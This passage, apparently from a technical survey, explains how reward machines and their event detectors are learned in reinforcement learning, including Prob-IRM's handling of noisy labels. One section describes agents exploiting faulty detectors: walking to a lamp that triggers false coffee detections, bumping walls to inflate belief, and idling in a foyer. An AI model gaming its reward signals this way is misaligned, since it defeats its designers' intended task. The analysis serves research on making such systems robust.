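Even a complete vocabulary may not be enough. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a small grid in which an invisible force pulls the agent down. When the agent tries to move up, it moves down instead 90% of the time. Pressing a button turns the force off or on. The agent earns 1 for reaching a cookie, so it should press the button first. With the events "button" and "cookie", a perfect machine needs just two states, one for each setting of the force.

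LRM's objective does not favour that machine, because it depends only on which labels can come next and treats a 10% chance the same as a 100% chance. The agent sometimes manages to move up against the force, so an empty label can be followed by another empty label, "button" or "cookie" whether the force is on or off. Both states therefore have the same set of possible next labels after an empty label, and the two-state machine scores the same as a machine with one state. If the force always stopped the agent, the cookie would be out of reach until the agent pressed the button, and the sets would differ.

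### What the limit theorem proves

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent's history can lead to only finitely many beliefs about the state of the environment. Their proof uses a vocabulary with a separate event for every action-observation pair, so it doesn't show that a designer's short list of events is enough to build a perfect machine.

A second theorem covers the limit in which the number and length of the traces grow without bound. If the agent always tries every action with at least some fixed probability, then any perfect machine with at most u_max states minimises the objective. But some machines that minimise the objective are not perfect, as the example with the invisible force shows. LRM is therefore not guaranteed to find a perfect machine, even with unlimited data and a search that always finds the minimum.

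The theorem also seems to assume that the labels include everything in an observation that helps predict what comes next. Its proof relies on a perfect machine predicting the next observation from the current one, while the objective predicts the next label from the current label, and the two agree only under this assumption. If a lamp visible from everywhere shows which room has the cookie, but no event in the vocabulary mentions it, the agent needs no memory and the one-state machine is perfect. The four-state machine still has a lower objective value, because the objective uses only labels. LRM may therefore use up states on facts the agent can already see.

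### Separate machines for rewards and surroundings

Wu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by learning two machines. An ordinary reward machine predicts rewards, and a "transition machine" predicts the next observation from its own state, the current observation and the action. In the example with the key, the transition machine tracks the key and the reward machine the toilet. The agent uses the states of both.

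Their method learns the transition machine and adds its state to every observation before learning the reward machine. Without this step, the reward machine also has to account for differences in reward that come from a locked door. On a 25 by 25 grid with 1,000 traces, the learned reward machine had 2 states with the step and 218 without it. The full method took about seven minutes, and an agent using the two machines learned an optimal policy.

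The method starts with a tree of all traces and merges states, like the heuristic in JIRP's experiments. On a 4 by 4 grid, it took 3.9 seconds, while the integer-programming method in *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) took about 5,500 seconds. The researchers did not test LRM, saying that its running time and quality depend on how one tunes its search.

Unlike LRM, this approach is guaranteed to return the smallest correct machine if the traces cover every state and transition of the correct machine and contain enough evidence to tell any two of its states apart. However, it works only in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. It could detect a force that always pulls the agent down, but not one that does so 90% of the time, and it can't handle a cookie that appears in a random room.

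## Learning when the event detectors make mistakes

LRM can track facts the agent no longer sees, but like JIRP and ISA, it needs correct labels. In a real building, the label "coffee" would come from a sensor or an image classifier, which will sometimes miss a coffee machine and sometimes report one that isn't there. ISA must explain every trace it stores, so a few wrong labels can make it add states for events that never happened, or leave it with no machine that fits the traces. Prob-IRM, which Parac and colleagues first described in 2024 and extended in October 2026, adapts ISA to unreliable detectors. It replaces each label with a set of probabilities and allows the learner to leave some traces unexplained.

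### What a detection is worth

Two numbers describe a detector. Its sensitivity is the probability that it fires when the event occurs, and its specificity is the probability that it stays silent when the event does not occur. Suppose both are 0.99 for the coffee detector. Two of the 108 squares in the office have coffee machines, so the probability of coffee before any reading is 2/108. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of coffee once the detector has fired:

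(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

The other 35% comes from false alarms on squares without a coffee machine. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the squares, the agent is at a coffee machine 200 times, and the detector fires on 198 of them. It also fires on 1% of the other 10,600 visits, so 106 of its 304 detections are false.

The office occupies a single square, so when an equally good office detector fires, it is right only 48% of the time. Non-detections are much more reliable. If the coffee detector does not fire, the probability of coffee is about 0.0002.

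Parac and colleagues describe detectors by "sensor confidence", the probability that an event occurred if its detector fired. They tested confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. With two coffee machines among 108 squares, a confidence of 0.8 requires a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.995, and a confidence of 0.9 requires about 0.998. The detector in the example above, which is right 99% of the time, is therefore worse than any they tested.

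### Traces that the learner may leave unexplained

ILASP, the logic-learning system that Prob-IRM shares with ISA, needs definite facts such as "coffee at step 1". To produce them, Prob-IRM randomly samples whether each event happened at each step, using the event's probability. If coffee has probability 0.65 at a step, that step becomes {coffee} in about 65% of the samples and {} in the rest. Prob-IRM draws ten traces from each attempt, deletes empty labels and immediate repeats, and marks all ten with the attempt's outcome.

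Some of these samples are wrong, so we can't expect any machine to explain them all. Prob-IRM therefore gives each distinct trace a penalty, and ILASP searches for the machine with the lowest sum of rule lengths and penalties for unexplained traces. The penalty is proportional to the number of copies of the trace divided by the number of samples with the same outcome. Without that division, the first machine for the Coffee task included only the rule that breaking a decoration ends the attempt, because an agent that moves at random breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee.

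This simplified example uses a coffee detector with confidence 0.8 and a perfect office detector. The data are ten successful attempts and ten attempts that reached the office without coffee. Prob-IRM scales the penalties to a fixed total, which is 3,200 by default. The example leaves out false alarms and the partial traces that Prob-IRM adds as unfinished examples.

| Sampled trace | Outcome | Copies | Penalty |
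|---|---|---|---|
| (coffee, office) | success | 80 | 1,280 |
| (office) | success | 20 | 320 |
| (office) | unfinished | 100 | 1,600 |

The last two rows contradict each other, so ISA would find no machine. The correct machine leaves only the second row unexplained, for a penalty of 320. A machine that accepts any visit to the office has a penalty of 1,600, as does one that never reports success. The correct machine needs a few more rules, but they add only a few points to its total, so ILASP chooses it.

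The total determines how heavily a missed trace counts relative to a rule. In the coffee-and-mail task, totals of 100 and 200 produced machines too simple to solve the task reliably.

Penalties also require a different search. ISA adds a state only when no smaller machine fits the data. With penalties, that search would stop too early, because even a very small machine can leave any number of traces unexplained and still be a valid solution. Prob-IRM instead allows up to ten states from the start and relies on rule lengths to keep the machine small.

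A rare trace may be a detector error or a real but unusual way to succeed. The two become harder to tell apart as the agent improves, because it repeats the same route and stops producing other traces. Prob-IRM therefore generates extra traces from its current machine by listing the routes to u_A and u_R and incomplete versions of each. These count a quarter as much as observed traces. They made learning much faster in the hardest of the ball tasks described below, but if the current machine contains a mistake, it will also generate traces that support that mistake.

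### Acting on a belief

With noisy labels, the agent can't be sure which state the machine is in. Prob-IRM keeps a probability for each state, and this list of probabilities is the belief ũ. After each step, the new belief in state u is

ũₜ₊₁(u) = Σ P(L) · ũₜ(u′),

where the sum covers every pair of an earlier state u′ and a label L for which δᵤ(u′, L) = u. P(L) is the probability of the whole label, which is the product of the probabilities that each event in it occurred and that each other event did not.

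If the agent starts on a bare square and the 0.99 coffee detector fires on the next one, the belief is 0.35 for u₀, 0.65 for u₁ and almost zero for u_A. A neural network receives these numbers together with the agent's observation and chooses the action. Parac and colleagues train it with PPO.

The agent's reward also depends on the belief. With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, the expected reward for a step is

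(ũₜ₊₁(u_A) − ũₜ(u_A)) − (ũₜ₊₁(u_R) − ũₜ(u_R)),

the increase in the belief in success minus the increase in the belief in failure. If the agent now walks to the office and a perfect office detector fires, its belief in u_A rises to about 0.65. It earns about 0.65 whether or not it really has the coffee. The success signal tells Prob-IRM when an attempt is over and whether the machine is right, but the agent's reward comes from the machine.

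### When to replace the machine

ISA learns a new machine whenever the success signal and the current machine disagree. With noisy labels, the detector may be at fault instead. Prob-IRM therefore measures the size of the disagreement at the end of each attempt by cross-entropy, which here is

error = −log(probability that the belief gave to the actual outcome).

If an attempt succeeds and the belief in u_A is 0.65, the error is 0.43. If it succeeds by a route that the machine lacks and the belief in u_A is only 0.01, the error is 4.6. Prob-IRM learns a new machine when the average error since the last change exceeds a threshold, which is 0.6 by default. An attempt has an error of 0.6 when its actual outcome had a probability of 55% under the belief.

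To prevent needless changes, Prob-IRM also waits for a minimum number of attempts after each search and adopts a new machine only if it scores better than the current one on the same traces. In the coffee-and-mail task, thresholds between 0 and 2 led to similar performance, which Parac and colleagues attribute largely to the score comparison.

Prob-IRM loses ISA's guarantee that the revisions will stop. Each new machine in ISA must explain every stored trace, but Prob-IRM can leave a trace unexplained even if an earlier machine explained it. Parac and colleagues show that this can lead to an endless cycle even with perfect labels. In their example, the agent succeeds by visiting either A or B. The penalties for leaving traces unexplained add up to 10, each extra transition in the machine adds 6 to the total, and Prob-IRM picks the machine with the lowest total. After one visit to A and two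 to B, the penalties are about 3 for A and 7 for B, so the chosen machine accepts only B. After two more visits to A, the penalties are 6 and 4, and the chosen machine accepts only A. The correct machine accepts both, but its second transition always adds at least as much to the total as it removes in penalties.

Cycling is unlikely to matter in practice because each switch needs about 22% more visits than the one before, so the hundredth machine would take about 500 million additional visits. With a total of 3,200 instead of 10, a transition with a penalty of 6 is also worth adding for all but very rare routes.

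### What the designer still has to supply

Prob-IRM no longer needs accurate labels, but it assumes that the probability of each event depends only on the reading of its own detector. Fog on a camera used to detect both coffee and the office would break this assumption, because both detectors would tend to fail together.

The designer must also know how noisy each detector is. In the experiments, the researchers set the sensitivity and specificity themselves and estimated the priors from how often each event occurred in the environment. Someone with a real robot would need a sample of correctly labelled data to measure these numbers. As in ISA, the vocabulary of events is fixed in advance, so Prob-IRM cannot discover an event that is missing from it.

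Finally, the success signal must never be wrong. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable if a person supervises the agent and can judge whether it has completed the task. This assumption may be reasonable when the task is delivering a cup of coffee, but it would not have been for the care robot.

Learning from noisy labels does not solve ISA's problem with buildings where the agent can reach the office only through the coffee room. Noise may occasionally help, though, because if the office detector fires by mistake before the agent has reached the coffee, the data contain a trace in which "office" did not lead to success.

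### Results at three levels of noise

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM in OfficeWorld and in WaterWorld, a box of moving coloured balls where the agent must touch balls of certain colours. They ran each office task on five sets of ten random maps and each ball task with five random starting arrangements. In the main tests, only the detector for the task's first event was noisy, except that the coffee and mail detectors were both noisy when the agent had to fetch coffee and mail.

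The comparison included three other agents. One had a correct handcrafted machine and tracked a belief over its states, one used ISA, and one used PPO with a recurrent network and no machine.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | matches the handcrafted machine at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, but learns more slowly | good at 1.0, much worse at 0.9 and 0.8 | never succeeds consistently |
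| coffee and mail | comparable to the handcrafted machine at all three levels | good at 1.0, even worse with noise than in the Coffee task | fails at all three levels |
| A to D in order | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, less reliable at 0.8 | good at 1.0, does not converge with noise | fails at all three levels |
| red, green, blue in order | close to the handcrafted machine at all three levels | good at 1.0, much worse with noise | learns much more slowly |
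| red before green, blue at any time | matches the handcrafted machine, also in speed | worse with noise | learns more slowly but succeeds |
| red, green, blue, cyan in order | succeeds at all three levels | fails even at 1.0 | makes no progress |

The weaker result for A to D at 0.8 came from one particularly difficult run. ISA failed on the four-colour task even with perfect labels, so we can learn little about noise from its failure there. Parac and colleagues blame this failure on their parallel training setup, which gave ISA many counterexamples at once and made its searches run out of time.

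The recurrent policy had disadvantages besides lacking a machine. Its LSTM had 32 units, the largest size the researchers tried, and only the agents with machines received shaping rewards. In the Coffee task, however, Prob-IRM reached a similar final performance with and without shaping, so the lack of shaping probably does not explain the recurrent policy's failure there.

Parac and colleagues also tested a simpler version of Prob-IRM that avoids beliefs by treating an event as certain whenever its probability exceeds a cut-off. In the Coffee task, with all relevant detectors at confidence 0.8, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event and left the agent nothing to learn from. With a suitable cut-off, penalised examples were therefore enough to learn this short task without beliefs. Using beliefs removes the need to choose a cut-off, but computing them requires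 knowledge of the noise, which would also help the designer choose one.

When the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy, Prob-IRM did better with its learned machine than with the handcrafted one, even though the handcrafted machine was correct. The handcrafted machine includes a direct transition from u₀ to u_A for a square with both coffee and the office. At every step there is a tiny probability that both events occurred unnoticed or that the agent has already completed the task, and these probabilities add up over a long attempt. Prob-IRM ends an attempt once the combined belief in u_A and u_R reaches 0.5, so this could end attempts too early. The learned machine moved belief towards u_A more slowly.

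#### Longer tasks

In a separate test, Parac and colleagues set the detectors' confidence to 0.8 and varied the number of locations that the agent had to visit in order. Agents performed well with up to three locations, worse with four and far worse with five. According to the researchers, this is because error-free traces of successful runs become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. With every detector at 0.8, a sampled trace includes all three visits in 51% of cases (0.8³) and all five in 33% (0.8⁵).

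That decline is too gradual to explain the sudden drop by itself. The reward may be part of the problem, because it shrinks in the same proportion. An agent that completes five visits, with one detection for each, ends with a belief in u_A of about 0.33 and receives a reward of about 0.33 instead of 1. Its error is then 1.1, above the threshold of 0.6, even if the machine is correct. The longer tasks may also be harder to complete by chance, and the researchers did not repeat the test of five locations with perfect detectors.

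Noise also made the search for a machine more expensive. The table gives ILASP's share of the total running time.

| Task | Confidence 1.0, average | Confidence 0.8, average | Confidence 0.8, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| coffee and mail | 0.02% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| A to D in order | 0.2% | 27% | 75% |
| red, green, blue, cyan in order | 3.9% | 5.8% | 31% |

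A faster search might therefore help with long tasks. *Noise-Robust Reward Machine Induction via Probabilistic Modeling and Genetic Local Search* (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes PI-GLS, which has most of the same parts as Prob-IRM: probabilities for uncertain labels, sampled traces, inductive logic programming and shaping rewards based on the belief. It adds a genetic search, which repeatedly varies candidate machines and keeps the better ones. Zhu and colleagues report faster learning and performance comparable to that of handcrafted machines, even under severe noise. However, a better search would not make long error-free traces more common, so it could remove only part of the difficulty.

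#### Detectors trained from data

In the main tests, the simulated detectors had exactly the error rates that Prob-IRM assumed. In a more realistic test, Parac and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each event on 1,000 random attempts at the Coffee task. They measured each classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real events that it detects. A perfect detector scores 1. The average score was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations.

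Neither Prob-IRM nor the handcrafted machine reached the best possible performance with these classifiers, but Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handcrafted machine. Most of the loss therefore came from the classifiers rather than from learning the machine. The classifiers also needed correctly labelled training data, so Prob-IRM saved less manual work in this test than the result alone might suggest.

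### Errors that repeat

The belief update treats every reading as new evidence, which is wrong if the agent stays in the same place. For example, if the agent steps onto the coffee square and then walks into the wall twice, it doesn't move, but each time Prob-IRM receives the same 0.65 probability of coffee and updates the belief again.

| Readings on the square | Belief in u₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
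| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.96 |

All k readings come from one square, which either has a coffee machine or does not. The calculation treats them as if they came from k different squares, each with a 65% chance of coffee, so it gives a belief of roughly 1 − 0.35ᵏ. If the detector always gives the same answer on that square, readings after the first add no information and the belief should stay at 0.65.

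The update is also wrong if the detector's errors are independent from one reading to the next. If the detector reports coffee and then reports nothing on the same square, the second reading should make the agent doubt the first. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, the two readings cancel out and the probability of coffee should return to 2/108. Prob-IRM leaves it at 0.65, because it takes the second reading only as evidence that the agent has not picked up coffee at this step, and a machine in u₁ stays there until something else happens.

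The belief rises slowly even without a detection. On a bare square where the detector reports nothing, the probability of coffee is about 0.0002 per step. After 500 steps, the longest attempt allowed in the Coffee task, an agent that never moved would have a belief of about 9% that it had coffee.

Parac and colleagues report that this made little practical difference in their experiments. Their trained classifiers are the most relevant test, because a fixed classifier gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. Performance did suffer with those classifiers, but they also made more kinds of error than the simulated detectors, so the test does not show how much of the loss came from repeating the same errors.

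### What happens when the machine is known

Two years earlier, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied repeated errors in a simpler setting in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. They gave the agent the correct reward machine and asked only how it should act when the labels are uncertain. The agent received the true rewards during training.

In principle, the quality of the detectors then makes no difference to the best policy. Li and colleagues prove this for policies that can use the agent's entire history, because everything the detectors report is computed from that history anyway. In practice, good estimates of the machine's state make the policy much easier to learn. The researchers compared three ways to estimate it:

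- "Naive" treats the detectors' best guesses as true labels and follows the machine.
- "Independent belief updating" is the rule that Prob-IRM later adopted.
- "Temporal dependency modelling" skips the labels and predicts a belief over machine states directly from the history.

The running example is a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. It assigns a 60% chance of gold to one square that contains only pyrite, and 30% to another. With the naive method, the robot often dug at the 60% square and went straight to the depot. With independent updating, it dug at the same square repeatedly. Two attempts at the 30% square raise its belief that it has gold to 51%, and ten raise it to 97%, although digging there can never produce gold.

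For this task, the researchers fixed the problem by counting only the first dig on each square. That works if the agent can recognise a place it has visited, but not with camera images that are never exactly the same. For the other tasks, they trained a recurrent network to predict the machine's state, which let the network learn to identify repeated readings.

The tasks were driving past a traffic light, cleaning a kitchen, and steering a robot car to touch a pillar of a named colour. In all of them, the agent with the recurrent network learned about as fast and performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels. The other two methods did well on some tasks and badly on others. A recurrent policy that did not use the machine made little progress.

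This remedy depends on true labels, because the network learns from the true machine states, which are the states the machine reaches when it reads those labels. To train the network, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 attempts for each task and recorded the true labels and machine states at every step, a total of 3.7 million steps for the pillar task.

The remedy is even harder to combine with Prob-IRM, which changes its machine during training. Each new machine has different states, so the network would need new training targets. A designer who had true labels and outcomes for 2,000 varied attempts could give them to ISA and learn the machine without noise. The method therefore suits a robot that has perfect labels in a laboratory or simulator and loses them once it is in use.

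### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A detector's error rate is an average over the situations used to measure it. Two coffee detectors with the same average can have very different effects on a reward-seeking agent. The first mistakenly fires at random on 1% of visits to any bare square. The second is right on 105 of the 106 bare squares but always fires on the remaining one, perhaps because a lamp there looks like a coffee machine. Both have a specificity of about 0.99, so Prob-IRM would assign a probability of 0.65 to a detection from either.

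With the first detector, the agent cannot deliberately trigger a false alarm. It could wait beside the office for one, but that would take 100 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to 37% of its value, so fetching real coffee is usually better.

With the second detector, if the lamp is closer to the office than the nearest coffee machine, Prob-IRM gives more reward for going to the lamp than to the machine, because the belief rises by the same amount in fewer steps. If there is also a wall to walk into, two extra steps raise the final reward from about 0.65 to 0.96, while discounting reduces it by only about 2%. An agent that learns to do this is maximising its reward correctly, like the agent that stood at the water in Hungry Thirsty.

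Training can therefore make a detector less reliable than it was when the designer tested it. An agent that moves at random reaches the lamp on about one visit in a hundred. A trained agent may go there in every attempt, and then every coffee detection is false.

The experiments by Li and colleagues offer some direct evidence that trained policies end up relying on such errors. Besides the repeated digging, they describe two cases:

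- In the driving task, the car has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the colour of the light when it reverses into the intersection. With the naive method, the agent often reversed through the red light to save time.
- In the kitchen task, the agent cannot see which chores need doing until it enters the kitchen. With independent updating, it often stayed in the foyer, while its belief that all the chores were done kept rising.

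Unlike random noise, these errors depend on what the agent does. In the driving and kitchen tasks, the problems remained even when the researchers kept training the detectors on data from the agent's own behaviour. In the foyer, each estimate could be reasonable, since a chore may well have a small chance of being done already. The mistake was adding up the same small chance at every step.

However, the evidence is limited to descriptions of behaviour in small simulated tasks, and the agents received true rewards during training. Staying in the foyer earned them nothing, and running the red light brought a delayed penalty. They seem to have acted badly because their estimate of the machine's state was wrong, not because fooling the detector earned them reward. Prob-IRM does reward the agent for a higher belief, so the incentive to fool the detector should be stronger there, but Parac and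 colleagues did not test a detector with a fault that the agent could seek out.

Prob-IRM does have one safeguard, the success signal. When the agent arrives from the lamp with a belief in u_A of 0.65, the signal is still "unfinished", which the belief had given a probability of only 0.35. The error is 1.05, or 3.2 if the agent has waited at the lamp first. Both are well above 0.6, so Prob-IRM would learn a new machine after a run of such attempts. But the trips to the lamp and to the coffee machine both give the trace (coffee, office), so any new machine would treat them the same way. To stop the agent from going to the lamp, the designer would have to reward it according to the success signal or correct the detector.

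## Learning the event detectors as well

Prob-IRM allows for its detectors' mistakes but never improves the detectors. Other methods learn the labelling function too, some from repeated sensor readings and others from rewards or labelled trajectories.

### Estimating which events hold where

Verginis and colleagues adapted JIRP, the method for exact labels, to a building the agent does not know. The agent has the list of events, a sensor for each event and its true rewards. It starts with a rough estimate of the probability that each event holds on each square, and updates these estimates by Bayes' rule.

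Let b be the current probability of coffee on a square. The sensor reports coffee with probability T if coffee is there and with probability F if it is not. After a detection, the new probability is

bT / (bT + (1 − b)F),

and after a reading without a detection it is

b(1 − T) / (b(1 − T) + (1 − b)(1 − F)).

With the coffee detector from the previous section (T = 0.99 and F = 0.01), one detection raises b from 2/108 to 0.65, and a second on the same square raises it to 0.99. If the second reading detects nothing, b returns to 2/108. Prob-IRM cannot make this correction because it keeps no record of individual squares.

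Given enough independent readings, the agent can tell whether there is coffee even with a poor sensor, as long as T and F differ. Each detection multiplies the odds of coffee by T/F, and each reading without a detection multiplies them by (1 − T)/(1 − F). With T = 0.5 and F = 0.4, the agent needs roughly 225 readings to go from even odds to 99% certainty. It can also learn as much from a sensor that is always wrong as from a perfect one, if it knows that the sensor is always wrong.

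So the agent must know T and F, and the errors must be independent. If a lamp looks like a coffee machine every time, more readings only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

### Two estimates and a restart

If the labels changed after every reading, the stored traces would soon contradict each other. The agent therefore keeps a running estimate, which it updates with every new reading, and a working estimate, which stays fixed for a while and supplies the labels. It labels an event as present if the event's probability under the working estimate is at least 0.5. JIRP's usual loop runs on these labels.

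After each episode, the agent measures how far apart the two estimates are, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If h and j are the working and running probabilities of one event on one square, and m is their average, the divergence is

H(m) − ½H(h) − ½H(j), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The agent adds this up over all squares and events. If the total reaches a threshold, the agent copies the running estimate into the working one, discards its machine, counterexamples and policy, and starts again. The experiments used a threshold of 10⁻⁵, so changing a single probability from 0.5 to 0.505 was enough to cause a restart.

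Starting again is drastic, but in the ten-square building from the first section, a single wrong label can leave no machine that fits. Suppose the agent wrongly places an obstacle on the free square above the office. Bringing coffee through that square earns 1 and bringing it through the real obstacle beside the office earns 0, but both routes can produce the same trace, ({}, {coffee}, {}, {obstacle}, {office}), so no machine can fit both. Once the search reaches its limit on the number of states, the agent continues with its last valid machine.

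Other errors are harmless. If the task is to bring coffee or water, an agent that mistakes water for coffee can still learn a machine that predicts every reward.

### The guarantee and the experiments

The method converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if the working labels are correct on every square from some episode onwards and if episodes are as long as JIRP's theorem requires. The first condition assumes away the new difficulty, because with correct labels the method is JIRP. As evidence that the estimate becomes correct, the researchers give plots for 500 random combinations of T and F in each of four cases, but no proof.

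Their largest experiment used 75 floor plans of real houses, with five runs on each. The agent had to visit a bedroom or office and then the kitchen. Some sensors had the error rates of a neural network trained on 3,000 other floor plans to guess room types, and others had random error rates.

| Sensor | Steps until half the runs succeeded | Average number of restarts |
|---|---|---|
| neural network, new error rates every episode | 44,400 | 1.6 |
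| neural network, fixed error rates | 48,900 | 2.8 |
| random rates between 0.1 and 0.9 | 40,100 | 3.7 |
| random rates between 0.4 and 0.5 | 45,700 | 6.6 |
| random initial labels, never updated | 189,900 | – |

The last row leaves out 12 floor plans on which the search for a machine took too long. In the other rows, the quality of the sensor made little difference, because the labels settled long before the policy did. It also made little difference on a harder task in the 12 by 9 office, where the agent had to fetch coffee, then mail, and reach the office without hitting an obstacle. Half the runs succeeded within 776,000 steps, whether the sensor was perfect or always wrong.

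These results depend on favourable conditions. The simulated sensors made errors at exactly the rates the agent assumed, and in the method as described, the agent receives a reading about every square at every step, not only the square it occupies. Q-learning and a neural-network version of it failed in the office, but they used random labels and never updated them, so the comparison provides little evidence about the value of a reward machine. Inferring machines with more than seven states took unreasonably long.

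Continuous environments are a more basic problem. The office needs a table of 108 × 8 = 864 probabilities for the full vocabulary, but a robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so it could not collect several readings for one entry. Verginis and colleagues suggest a neural network for the policy. They also point out that events divide a continuous space into a finite number of regions, with the same events holding throughout each region. However, the agent would have to know the borders of those regions, and it does not know them without a labelling function.

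### Training a detector through the machine

A neural network detector can apply what it learned from one image to similar images, so it does not need a table of places. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (*Neural Reward Machines*, 2024) train such a detector from rewards alone. Their agent starts with the correct reward machine but does not know what the machine's events look like (they call these events symbols). For example, the agent knows that "coffee" must come before "office", but has to work out which images these words refer to.

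For each observation, the detector outputs a list of probabilities pₜ, one for each symbol. The probabilities add up to 1, because the method assumes that exactly one symbol holds at a time, and one symbol can stand for "nothing here". The machine consists of matrices. For each symbol i, the matrix Mᵢ gives the probability of moving from each machine state to each other state, and the matrix R gives the reward in each state. If the machine is known, all these entries are 0 or 1. The predictions are

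qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] · (qₜ₋₁Mᵢ) and rₜ = qₜR,

where qₜ lists the probabilities of the machine states and rₜ those of the possible rewards.

Prob-IRM updates its belief in much the same way, but Umili and colleagues also use the formulas to train the detector. Because the formulas contain only sums and products, a program can calculate how a small change in the detector would change the predicted reward. It then adjusts the detector to bring the predictions closer to the rewards the agent received.

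Suppose an agent in the Coffee task sees two images and then receives a reward of 1. The untrained detector gives the first image a 20% chance of being coffee and the second a 60% chance of being the office. Only coffee followed by office leads to u_A, so the predicted probability of the reward is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the error is −log 0.12, or about 2.1. Training reduces the error by raising both probabilities. It pushes harder on the first, because the slope of the error is −1/0.2 = −5 for the first and −1/0.6 ≈ −1.7 for the second. If the reward had been 0, training would have lowered both probabilities.

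In longer tasks, a reward that comes only at the end reveals little. In one test task, the agent must visit a pickaxe, lava and a door in any order. A final reward shows that the last image was one of the three, but not which one or what the earlier images were. Umili and colleagues therefore had the environment give higher rewards as the agent got closer to finishing, which divided the task's eight machine states into four reward levels. Giving these rewards requires recognising every step of progress, which the simulator did in the experiments using the true labels.

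The agents trained on eight tasks in a small grid inspired by Minecraft. They received either their coordinates or an image of the grid, and the program retrained the detector every 120 episodes. The agents performed almost as well as agents given the true labels, particularly when they received coordinates, and generally much better than agents with a recurrent network and no machine.

Detection was easy, though, because the items never moved. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) note in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* that with a fixed layout, a detector only has to recognise one image for each symbol.

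### Symbols that rewards cannot distinguish

Some mistakes in the detector never affect a reward. Suppose the agent must fetch coffee and mail in either order and bring both to the office. A detector that labels coffee as mail and mail as coffee leads to the same rewards as a correct one.

| What the agent reaches | Correct detector | Machine state | Swapped detector | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
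| coffee machine | coffee | has coffee | mail | has mail | 0 |
| mail | mail | has both | coffee | has both | 0 |
| office | office | u_A | office | u_A | 1 |

The two detectors predict the same rewards on every possible route, so no amount of training can determine which one is correct. Rewards for progress do not help, because "has coffee" and "has mail" are equally far from the end. The swap is harmless in this task, but if somebody reuses the detector for the Coffee task, the agent will bring mail and calculate a reward of 1.

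Umili and colleagues call such a mistake an unremovable reasoning shortcut. Their algorithm finds all of these shortcuts for a given task. With five symbols, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to rename them, including those that give several symbols the same name. The algorithm tests each renaming on short symbol sequences, discards it if it changes a reward, and tests the rest on longer sequences until adding more symbols can't make a difference. This took about a second or less per task, while a brute-force check took several minutes.

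The counts below are theirs and include the correct naming. The last column follows from the definition that a symbol is recoverable if no surviving renaming changes it.

| Task with symbols a to e | Renamings that change no reward | Recoverable symbols |
|---|---|---|
| visit a and b in any order | 54 | none |
| visit a, b and c in any order | 24 | none |
| visit a, then b | 27 | a, b |
| visit a, then b, and c at any time | 4 | a, b, c |
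| visit a and b in any order, never c | 8 | c |
| visit a and b in any order, never c or d | 8 | e |
| visit a, then b, never c | 4 | a, b, c |
| visit a, then b, never c or d | 4 | a, b, e |

In the first task, a and b can keep their names or swap, and each of the three unused symbols can take the name of any unused symbol, which gives 2 × 3³ = 54 renamings. Requiring a fixed order rules out the swap. A single forbidden symbol is recoverable because visiting it has a unique effect, but each of two forbidden symbols can still take the other's name.

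This is the best case, since the analysis assumes the agent has seen every possible sequence. If coverage is poor, more renamings will fit the data.

### One detector for many tasks

One extra task in which coffee must come before mail would rule out the swap, because a shared detector has to predict the rewards of both tasks. Pannacci and colleagues apply this idea by training one detector on 10,000 tasks written in temporal logic, each translated into its own machine. The agent knows which task it is doing and receives 1 for completing it, −1 for making it impossible and 0 otherwise. The variety of tasks makes up for the lack of rewards for progress.

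The detector usually learns little from episodes with no reward, so the program mostly stores episodes that ended with a reward of 1 or −1. It also stores episodes in which the detector's labels wrongly implied that the task was over.

A single policy learns all the tasks. After each step, the program shortens the formula to what remains, so "coffee, then office" becomes "office" once the detector reports coffee. A second neural network turns the remaining formula into an input for the policy, which lets the agent attempt tasks it has never practised.

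The tests used a 7 by 7 grid of items and FlatWorld, a continuous plane with coloured zones. Both had a new layout in every episode, and the agent saw only images. The table gives average returns, where 1 means every attempt succeeded. The older method, which Kuo and colleagues published in 2020, also works without a labelling function and builds a separate network for each formula from learned parts.

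| Tasks | Learned detector | True labels | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| grid, up to four sequences of up to five steps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| grid, sequences of 15 steps, not practised | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.430 |
| grid, sequences with a forbidden item | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| FlatWorld, one sequence of up to three steps | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| FlatWorld, sequences with a forbidden zone | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

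In the grid, the detector became reliable within a million frames, about 5% of the training run. It learned fastest from tasks with a forbidden item, because failures also produced a reward signal. In FlatWorld, the learned detector reached more than 95% accuracy, but agents failed to learn the tasks with a forbidden zone even when given the true labels, so the difficulty was in learning how to act.

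This is much stronger evidence than the fixed grid provided, but the method needs correct outcomes for thousands of different tasks. A simulator can produce them automatically because it has the true labels, whereas a person would have to watch each attempt and check it against that attempt's formula. The detector also still assumes that only one symbol occurs at a time. Pannacci and colleagues point out that using a separate symbol for every combination of events would remove this limit. The office would then need 256 symbols, one for each possible label, and the agent would need experience of each one that matters.

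### Learning the machine at the same time

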